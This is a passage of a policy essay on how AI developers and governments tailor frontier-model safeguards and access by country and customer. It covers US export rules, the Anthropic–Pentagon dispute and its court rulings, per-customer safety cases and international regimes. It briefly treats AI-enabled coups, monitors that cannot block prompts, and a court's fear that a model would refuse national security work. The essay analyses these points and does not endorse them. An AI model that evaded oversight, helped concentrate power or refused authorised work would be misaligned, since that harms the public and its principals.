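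Chatham House criticised the government's volatility more than its decision to intervene. Companies and allies couldn't plan around rules that changed three times in less than three weeks. The institute also argued that restrictions won't completely stop powerful models from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow development. Those arguments weaken the case for export controls as a long-term way of containing AI, but they apply less to the official's narrower aim of delaying foreign use by a few weeks.

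Its most important criticism was that blocking foreign access also blocks safety institutes and allied experts who could help assess the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Anthropic would have needed a licence before the institute's foreign staff could use the model again. An access rule can therefore make the capability finding less reliable by excluding foreign testers who could check it.

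### Government control after June

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without using an export order. OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before releasing them on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. According to Axios, it also complained that government reviews of this kind weren't sustainable.

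By mid-July the arrangement seemed to be spreading. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC, the administration was now choosing which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

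The denial and the reports may both be accurate. Under the June executive order, officials can help choose early partners without formally approving the release. But developers now know that the government could limit a model's distribution if they reject its choices. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process, Kessler replied that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

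The criteria stayed largely hidden. In late July the administration was close to finishing its review framework, but it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). In September *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret, and that large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" program, which gives companies access to the most advanced models before their public release.

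A company outside these programs therefore can't tell whether it was excluded because of its security, its nationality or something else. Foreign governments also can't tell whether officials decide that a model is dangerous before considering who may use it, or whether the model's likely customers affect that decision.

The voluntary accord that several AI companies signed with the White House in September doesn't appear to settle which countries may use their models. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also lists commitments on board reviews and controls on what models do without permission, but none on access by country.

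For chips, by contrast, the government published detailed rules. A regulation that took effect on 19 November restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that rent computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the aim is to stop companies getting round limits on physical shipments by using chips in third countries. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

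The chip rule handles technical description and nationality in separate steps. The control list first identifies chips by their performance. A second provision requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide customers from the listed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. Computing power for a French customer doesn't count towards the limit, but the customer's nationality affects only whether the exporter needs a licence, not how BIS classifies the chips. The nationality test is also practical because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on each user's citizenship.

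The regulation makes other distinctions between countries. Exports of these chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because the government sees a higher risk that the chips will end up in China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). American-owned companies in those countries can qualify for an exemption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only pre-approved organisations.

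The same regulation deleted the 2025 list entry for model weights. American export law now has published performance limits for AI chips but not for AI models, so the government would have to write a new rule or send another private letter to stop a foreign customer from getting a model.

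## What changes when safeguards are tailored to one government?

The American government can block foreign customers from using a model, but it is also a customer, and some of its work breaks a developer's ordinary rules. A developer can change its safeguards or use rules for that customer alone. These changes do not alter the finding about the model's capabilities, but they make the case for accepting the remaining risk depend on who the customer is.

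### How developers loosen the rules for a government

The simplest way to tailor safeguards to one government is by contract. In 2024, when Anthropic made two of its models available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud, it wrote exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and give early warning of military activity. The rest of the policy still applied, including its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

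A general clause in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company tailor use restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges that the contract and the safeguards deal adequately with the potential harms. Anthropic considers how well the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, what protections exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. The clause names no country, so in principle a Brazilian or Polish ministry could qualify. But the oversight factor requires Anthropic to assess a country's political system, and an agency of a one-party state would presumably do badly on that factor however well it protected the model.

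Anthropic limited these exceptions to models at ASL-2, the safety level for models that need only the company's basic protections. A model at that level hasn't crossed a weapons threshold, so looser use rules for a government can't undo the safeguards that crossing one would require. The limit was still on Anthropic's help page in March 2026, ten months after the company began applying ASL-3 protections. The limit is harder to interpret now that Anthropic relies less on fixed safety levels.

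A developer can also exempt a customer from refusals and classifiers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's prompts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Public-health scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and the wording of a question often doesn't reveal whether a scientist or a terrorist wrote it.

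If many customers need the same exemption, the developer can make a separate version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, switches users to an older model when it detects possible misuse (Masnick, 2026). The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users, since March 2025. A version that only refuses less doesn't need a new capability finding, because Anthropic already tests its models with their refusals removed, but a version with extra training on military or scientific material might need one.

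The most far-reaching change is running the model on the government's own systems. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found it undisputed that Anthropic's role there ends once it has supplied the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything.

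The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the public help page suggests. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic may not regard an authorised military attack as a "malicious" cyber operation, but someone who read only the public list would probably have assumed the company forbade such attacks.

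### When the trusted user is the threat

A threshold exists to trigger safeguards, so a developer that removes them for one customer has to put something in their place. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" before it gave trusted users a version with reduced safeguards. Besides vetting and monitoring, these controls could include secure access, logs and plans for responding to incidents. Much depended on them, because the policy's red-teaming requirement applied to generally accessible systems, which would not include a version for one ministry.

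This criterion was part of the ASL-3 standard, which protected against amateurs and other non-state attackers. A government ministry is neither, so the main dangers in giving it an unrestricted model are that an outsider steals the model or that an employee goes rogue. The ministry can deal with both through ordinary security measures, such as checking employees' backgrounds, locking down its computers and keeping records of who asked what. For a threshold about amateurs, vetting can therefore reasonably replace some of the classifiers.

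CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programs, would have been different. Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard that it expected to apply, so nobody knows whether trusted users would have had a similar route. If they had, vetting could have established that a customer was a defence ministry and that its staff followed orders. But if the orders were to develop a weapon, obedient staff would increase the risk that the threshold describes. The customer can itself be a state weapons program, as when a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons uses a model in that work.

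Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let

risk = P(someone attempts misuse) × P(safeguards fail)

over a year, for one model that has crossed a threshold for help to state programs.

| User | Chance of attempted misuse | Chance that safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, with classifiers | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A vetted ministry, without classifiers | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
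| The same ministry, if its own weapons work counts as misuse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, misuse means theft or a rogue employee. With no classifiers, every attempt succeeds, but attempts are so rare that the risk is only twice that of the public deployment. If the ministry's monitoring stopped half the attempts, the two risks would be equal, and the developer could fairly claim equivalent assurance.

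The third row describes the same ministry, model and staff. The only change is that the developer now counts the ministry's own weapons work as misuse, which makes the risk 250 times higher. To bring the risk down to the public's level, the developer would need controls that failed only once in 500 attempts, but the people operating those controls would work for the government that wanted the weapon.

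A developer that reports the second row has decided that this state's gain in weapons doesn't count as harm. It would presumably decide otherwise for a hostile state whose ministry had equally good security. Because the capability finding and the quality of the controls are the same for both states, the difference in reported risk comes entirely from a geopolitical judgement, even though "equivalent levels of assurance" sounds like an engineering result.

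The developer also has to be very confident in that judgement. If it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the ministry's weapons work is harmful, this adds 0.005 to the risk, two and a half times the risk from theft and rogue staff. A safety case that covers only the security of the customer's computers would then leave out most of the risk.

### Can the customer's weapons work be left out?

A common reply is that software companies have no authority to overrule governments, which have lawful authority to defend their countries. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

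This is a serious argument about who should command an army, but it doesn't remove the risk. Every state with a weapons program can authorise it under its own law. If authorisation were enough to make a program acceptable, no state program would count as a danger, and a threshold for help to state programs would have no purpose. If it is enough only for some states, the developer still has to choose which ones.

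International law offers a more neutral test, at least for some weapons. Nearly every country has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so a developer could treat work on these weapons as misuse whether the ministry doing it is allied or hostile. This test would suit Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold, but it wouldn't work for nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguishes between five recognised nuclear powers and all other countries.

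Others would defend the weapons work as deterrence. They would argue that if an ally's stronger arsenal prevents a war, it may save more lives than it endangers, so the 0.5 in the table isn't a risk of harm. This may well be true in some cases, but it depends on whether rivals respond by building more weapons and whether the ally would ever strike first. Nobody can learn either from testing a model. A developer that relies on this argument is making a judgement about foreign policy, and it would be more honest to present it as one.

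A government may also want the model for defence in a narrower sense, such as developing vaccines, detecting outbreaks or repairing vulnerable software. The CDC's experience shows that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct this work, which is a good reason to tailor safeguards to an agency and a task instead of to a whole government. A health agency could then get answers about pathogens that the defence ministry couldn't. However, agencies can share what they learn. Research on stopping a pathogen from spreading can also look a lot like research on spreading it, and a developer that can't see the prompts has little chance of telling them apart.

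The remaining option is to loosen the technical safeguards and forbid weapons work in the contract, as Anthropic did in 2024. A contract probably reduces misuse, because government lawyers take it seriously and officials don't want a scandal. If it prevented nine out of ten of the ministry's attempts to use the model for weapons, the risk in the third row would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, which is still 25 times the figure for theft and rogue staff. A contract the developer can't monitor is also weakest in a war, when the government most wants the weapon.

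*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) disputes the assumption, shared by all these replies, that a trusted government is dangerous only to foreigners, if anyone. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group, possibly including a head of government who holds office legally, could seize power with far fewer accomplices. The paper therefore calls for rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and it opposes giving a few people exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

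Tailored safeguards can weaken both protections. A model that obeys every order from the defence ministry can't refuse one as a human officer could, and a version available only to the executive gives it an advantage over courts and legislatures. Vetting helps little because the executive usually does the vouching. Democratic oversight, the last of Anthropic's eligibility factors, is more relevant, but a coup would remove it after the government already had the model.

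Amodei shares part of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He was already negotiating with the Pentagon at the time over how it could use Claude.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together fairly smoothly until then. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the Pentagon's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

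In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

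Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two refusals. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is a judgement about the model, so the company could have given any army the same answer. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. This prohibition protected only Americans, and the same policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence. The safeguards therefore depended on the nationality of the people being watched as well as that of the customer.

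Neither refusal concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic had refused only two uses. If Anthropic did offer to drop its ban on weapons design, it offered to give up the restriction most relevant to a threshold about state programs. "All lawful uses" would then presumably include work on the American nuclear arsenal.

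Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law he said would let him compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

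On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

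### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin first ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

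Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misused a law that Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by adversaries. She also examined Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no way to do this. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

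On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing national security work. The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but wrote that what mattered under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

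The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court's majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. This reasoning is more convincing for the next model, in which the Pentagon's tests might miss an unwanted refusal, than for the one already in use, which will stay as it was when the Pentagon tested it.

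Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction seems important for safety policy because a buyer can plan around a published restriction or choose another product, but can't do either if the restriction is hidden.

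On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Michael has ruled out the company's return to the Pentagon, according to Stan (2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

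### Who sets the safeguards?

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many of the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" provision in such contracts, so a company that signed one after the order would normally have had to accept the wording that Anthropic refused.

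OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost the customer, so his description calls for some caution. A technical layer could protect more than a contract clause if OpenAI controls it and can see when it blocks something, but it protects less than its name suggests if the Pentagon can switch it off.

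A buyer with several capable suppliers can choose the one that asks for the fewest restrictions. One developer's refusal then limits only that developer's own involvement. Anthropic's two prohibitions will have little effect on autonomous weapons or surveillance if an equally good model is available without them. They could matter more if its model is clearly better, and Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker repeats.

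The Pentagon had a reasonable worry about operational control. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. But if a commander has to call a supplier during an attack, the supplier has some control over the operation, even if it only meant to be flexible. A fixed prohibition avoids this because the commander knows in advance what the model may not be used for.

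Anthropic also had a reasonable worry, because a government can change what counts as "lawful" by passing a new law or having its own lawyers reinterpret an old one. If a developer accepts lawfulness as the only limit, the government can loosen the safeguards without a new agreement and without the developer finding out. The safety argument then depends on how the government will act in the future as well as on how reliable it is now.

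Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation, but both rulings leave the government free to choose its suppliers. Neither ruling gives it a general power to dictate what a developer trains into a model, and Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. In practice, the developer decides what it is willing to build, and the government decides what to buy and what happens on its own computers. Either can walk away, though a government can punish a company that does. The terms they agree on are usually private. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had a senior officer review major contracts for consistency with its safety commitments, but much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's terms became public only because of the lawsuits.

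The D.C. Circuit's decision may also change where developers put their safeguards. On a government's own systems, the developer can't enforce the contract or act on monitoring, so only the restrictions trained into the model don't depend on the customer's cooperation. The majority treated those restrictions as a reason to fear the supplier. A company that wants to keep its military customers now has an incentive to train fewer refusals into the models it sells them and rely on promises instead.

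## How could one capability finding support different decisions for different states?

After finding that a model would substantially help a state weapons program, developers and lawmakers still have to decide which governments may use it. They could apply a single safeguard standard to everyone, or write a separate safety argument for each version of the model and the customers who get it. They could also name particular states in the threshold itself, or apply lighter restrictions to states that have joined a common safety regime with real enforcement. The vetted ministry that wants a model without classifiers would be treated differently under each approach.

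| Design | Who judges the ministry | What becomes public | What outsiders can check | If its government becomes an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single standard | Nobody, once the model is over the line | The threshold and the standard | Whether any known contract has looser rules | The safeguards stay the same |
| Argument for each version | The developer, perhaps with outside reviewers | The finding and a redacted argument | The reasoning, but often not the evidence | The developer rewrites one argument |
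| Named states | Whoever writes the list | The list, unless its authors keep it secret | Who is on the list, but not whether they belong there | The finding itself changes |
| Common regime | The regime's inspectors | The members and their duties | Compliance, if inspectors publish their results | Developers have to guard their weights against a former member |

### A single standard

Under a single standard, the ministry gets either the same filtered model as the public or no model. The developer doesn't have to decide whether an ally's weapons work is harmful, because its safeguards block that work for everyone.

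A single standard would mainly hurt customers with good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as the CDC's scientists. Biosecurity researchers have proposed managed access for specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. The riskier the tool, the more its users would have to prove about their identity, institution and purpose. A single standard would rule out managed access for any model above the capability threshold.

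Allowing no customer an exception would also discourage a developer from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had a similar incentive under its older policy, because a higher threshold could bring very costly protections or even a pause. The company cited this problem when it rewrote the policy. Without exceptions, a developer whose model crossed a threshold would also lose every contract for a less restricted version.

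Governments might not accept a single standard. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June 2026 required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer with a single standard would presumably lose those agencies' business to a more flexible competitor.

A single company may also be unable to meet a security standard strong enough to keep out every state. In a passage that Anthropic quotes, RAND expects that its top security level "will likely require assistance from the national security community". A developer that wanted to treat all states alike might therefore need help from one of them.

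### A separate argument for each version

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. Under the British Ministry of Defence's definition, the system must be safe "for a given application in a given environment". For an AI model, the environment includes the people using it. A developer could therefore use the same capability finding in each state's safety case and vary the rest of the argument.

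Anthropic has moved some way towards this. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should cover. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue about misalignment, so a reader who disagrees can point to the claim they reject. One of the claims is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

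A case for the ministry's version might need four claims:

1. The model would substantially help a state weapons program.
2. Outsiders are very unlikely to steal the ministry's copy.
3. The ministry would stop an employee who tried to misuse it.
4. The ministry's own weapons work won't use the model, or isn't harmful.

The case for the public version would start from the same first claim but then rely on classifiers and monitoring. Tests of the model can support the first claim, and security audits can support the second and third. The fourth claim is a judgement about a government, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Once the developer has written that claim down, readers are unlikely to mistake it for a technical finding.

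Developers don't currently have to write down how a model's risk differs from one state to another. Anthropic plans to analyse the risks of each model, grouping similar ones together, but doesn't promise a separate analysis for each group of customers. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits to defining levels of systemic risk, going ahead only if it decides the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, and reporting its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. But the developer sets the levels itself, and the code doesn't clearly require it to break down the remaining risk by customer.

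If the ministry's government became an adversary, the developer's options would depend on where the model runs. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls what each customer can do with it, so the developer could cut the ministry off the same day. It couldn't do that if the ministry ran its own copy. Anthropic is in roughly this position with the Pentagon. Any case for giving the ministry its own copy therefore has to hold for whatever the government may become, including after an election or a coup.

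Somebody also has to notice when a case is out of date. Anthropic's regular reports can be six months apart. Between them, it promises extra analysis when it has a significantly more capable model, but not when a customer's government changes. The EU code's trigger is more suitable because developers have to update their reports when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, which can include a material change in how customers use the model.

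Outside checking is the weak point. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on each risk report. Anthropic requires outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report covers a model over the company's automated research threshold and omits information that a researcher would need. Williams and Freund call this the company "grading its own homework". Anthropic may also redact the public version to comply with contracts or national security restrictions. A ministry would probably insist on both contractual and national security secrecy, so outsiders are least likely to see the part of the argument that concerns it.

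Reviewers with more access can separate judgements about risk and capability quite well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but they doubted its judgement about capability and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

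Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions in a companion report made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

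ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also lets four outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. They are mostly assigned to check whether the models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Anyone reviewing the ministry's version would also need the contract and the ministry's use rules.

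Separate cases can hide the total risk even when each one is sound. Suppose a developer supplies 20 ministries, each with the invented risk of 0.002 a year from theft and rogue staff. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰ ≈ 0.039

That is about 39 times the risk from the public version in the same example, although each ministry's risk is only twice as high. A developer that approves customers one at a time therefore also needs a limit on the total. It will be under pressure to exceed that limit, because every government can ask for the terms another one got.

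### Naming states in the threshold

A threshold could instead cover help to the weapons programs of named countries, such as North Korea and Russia. The finding would not cover the ministry's own program unless its country was added to the list. Whoever wrote the list would make the political judgement before anyone tested the model.

Listing particular states has one technical advantage, because testers could use intelligence about a specific program instead of imagining a typical team. Drafters who had particular countries in mind anyway would also be franker if they listed them than if they used a phrase such as "moderately resourced".

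If a threshold named particular states as adversaries, the finding would change whenever an alliance did. If an ally became an adversary, the developer might not have measured how much the model helps that state's program, since it had no reason to test for this earlier. That state's ministry might also already have a copy of the model. A Chinese developer could adopt the same threshold but name the United States, test an identical model, and reach the opposite result.

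People who want to favour allies can do so through access rules. OpenAI supplies NATO as an alliance, and Yeni Şafak reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month under that arrangement. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* describes a similar proposal for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from those partners.

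A developer can make different decisions for different states without finding that the model is less dangerous in allied hands. In cybersecurity, people use the term "differential access" for giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than likely attackers. A developer can decide who counts as a defender after it has measured the capability, and can change that decision without repeating the tests. Tests based on a named program could still provide extra evidence, but they don't need to define the threshold.

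### Lighter treatment inside a common regime

The fourth design also treats states differently, but according to whether they have accepted and kept certain obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a limited version of this design. For models that cross the CB-2 threshold, it bases the recommended level of security on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations. It applies the same idea to automated research and adds that actors inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

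The required security depends on the strongest attacker outside the regime. Suppose states A, B, C and D are the best at stealing models, in that order. If A and B join, developers need to keep out only C and anyone weaker. If only D joins, developers need as much security as before, because A is still outside. The regime saves developers effort only if it includes the most capable states, which are also the least likely to submit to inspection.

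Anthropic doesn't define "credible". It suggests that third parties should decide which developers have to justify their safety and whether the justifications are good enough. It also refers to an "industry-wide" regime and to "actors", so the members could be companies, states or both. A company's membership wouldn't by itself stop its government's spies from stealing weights, so a regime that justified weaker security would have to bind governments too.

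The exemption applies only to protections against the theft of weights. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic's recommended protections against harmful use include no exception for users backed by member states. If the ministry's government joined the regime, other members could stop guarding their weights against its hackers. The ministry's developer would still have to show that giving the ministry a less restricted model was safe, and address whether the ministry's weapons work counts as harm.

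Extending the lighter treatment to how states use a model would require a different kind of inspection, in which inspectors look at what a defence ministry does with the model, as nuclear inspectors look at reactors and fuel. Governments already resist showing their prompts to the company that supplied the model, so they are unlikely to show them to foreign inspectors.

Both passages are only recommendations for the industry, but the question has become more pressing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators it had met its automated research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

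No regime of the kind Anthropic describes exists yet, so for now its recommendation means defending against the strongest plausible attackers anywhere. The company is doing some of this work on its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has set up restricted computing clusters to make weights harder to steal and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive also wants a law that would have government agencies or licensed firms test models and let regulators block both releases and internal use.

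Those judges would be national, though, and a common regime needs judges that rivals accept. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on the country, and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China might well refuse to open its laboratories to inspectors from countries that deny it chips. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that authority over the most dangerous systems should rest with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. It proposes that the United Nations work with regional organisations and independent assessors. That would make membership fairer, but Chatham House notes that the current American administration prefers bilateral deals.

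*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors would rely partly on tracking AI chips. Large training runs need many chips, so these runs would probably be easier to check than how a ministry uses a finished model.

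*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses how states could verify each other's hardware and code, and how certain a verifier must be that another party is complying. Anthropic's exemption would require the verifier to be very certain, because other members' weights would be less well protected than before against a member that cheated.

A member that left would create the same problem more openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice. If an AI regime did the same and developers needed a year to raise their security, a departing state would have nine months in which the weights were easier to steal. To avoid this, developers would have to build the stronger defences in advance and keep them ready, which would cancel much of the saving. The regime could also become a group of allies if its founders refused a rival that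 met every condition.

### The minimum record

Developers could use separate arguments now, without waiting for a treaty and without rewriting a finding when an alliance changes. But the arguments will be long, and governments will want much of the detail kept secret. A short public record for each version would keep the judgement about capability apart from the judgement about a state. For the public version and the ministry's version of one model, it might look like this:

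| Entry | Public version | Ministry's version |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Would substantially help a state weapons program | Identical |
| The reference actor | A team of a stated size, budget and training, with stated baseline tools | Identical |
| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring by the developer | No classifiers; vetting, logs and security under the ministry's control |
| Whose use counts as harm | Any user's weapons work | Theft and misuse by rogue staff, but not the ministry's own weapons work, with the reason |
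| Who decided | A named officer of the developer | The same officer, any government consulted, and the date of the next review |

If the first two entries differ between the columns, the customer's identity has affected the measurement. Developers omit the fourth entry from what they publish more often than any other. It needs only a sentence or two, and a developer could usually publish it without revealing technical details or even the ministry's name.

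The last entry would require few new procedures. Anthropic already requires its board and its oversight trust to approve a risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. It could require the same approval when the case depends on trusting a government. If that government later became an adversary, the developer would have to revisit the last three entries, but the finding and the reference actor would not change.
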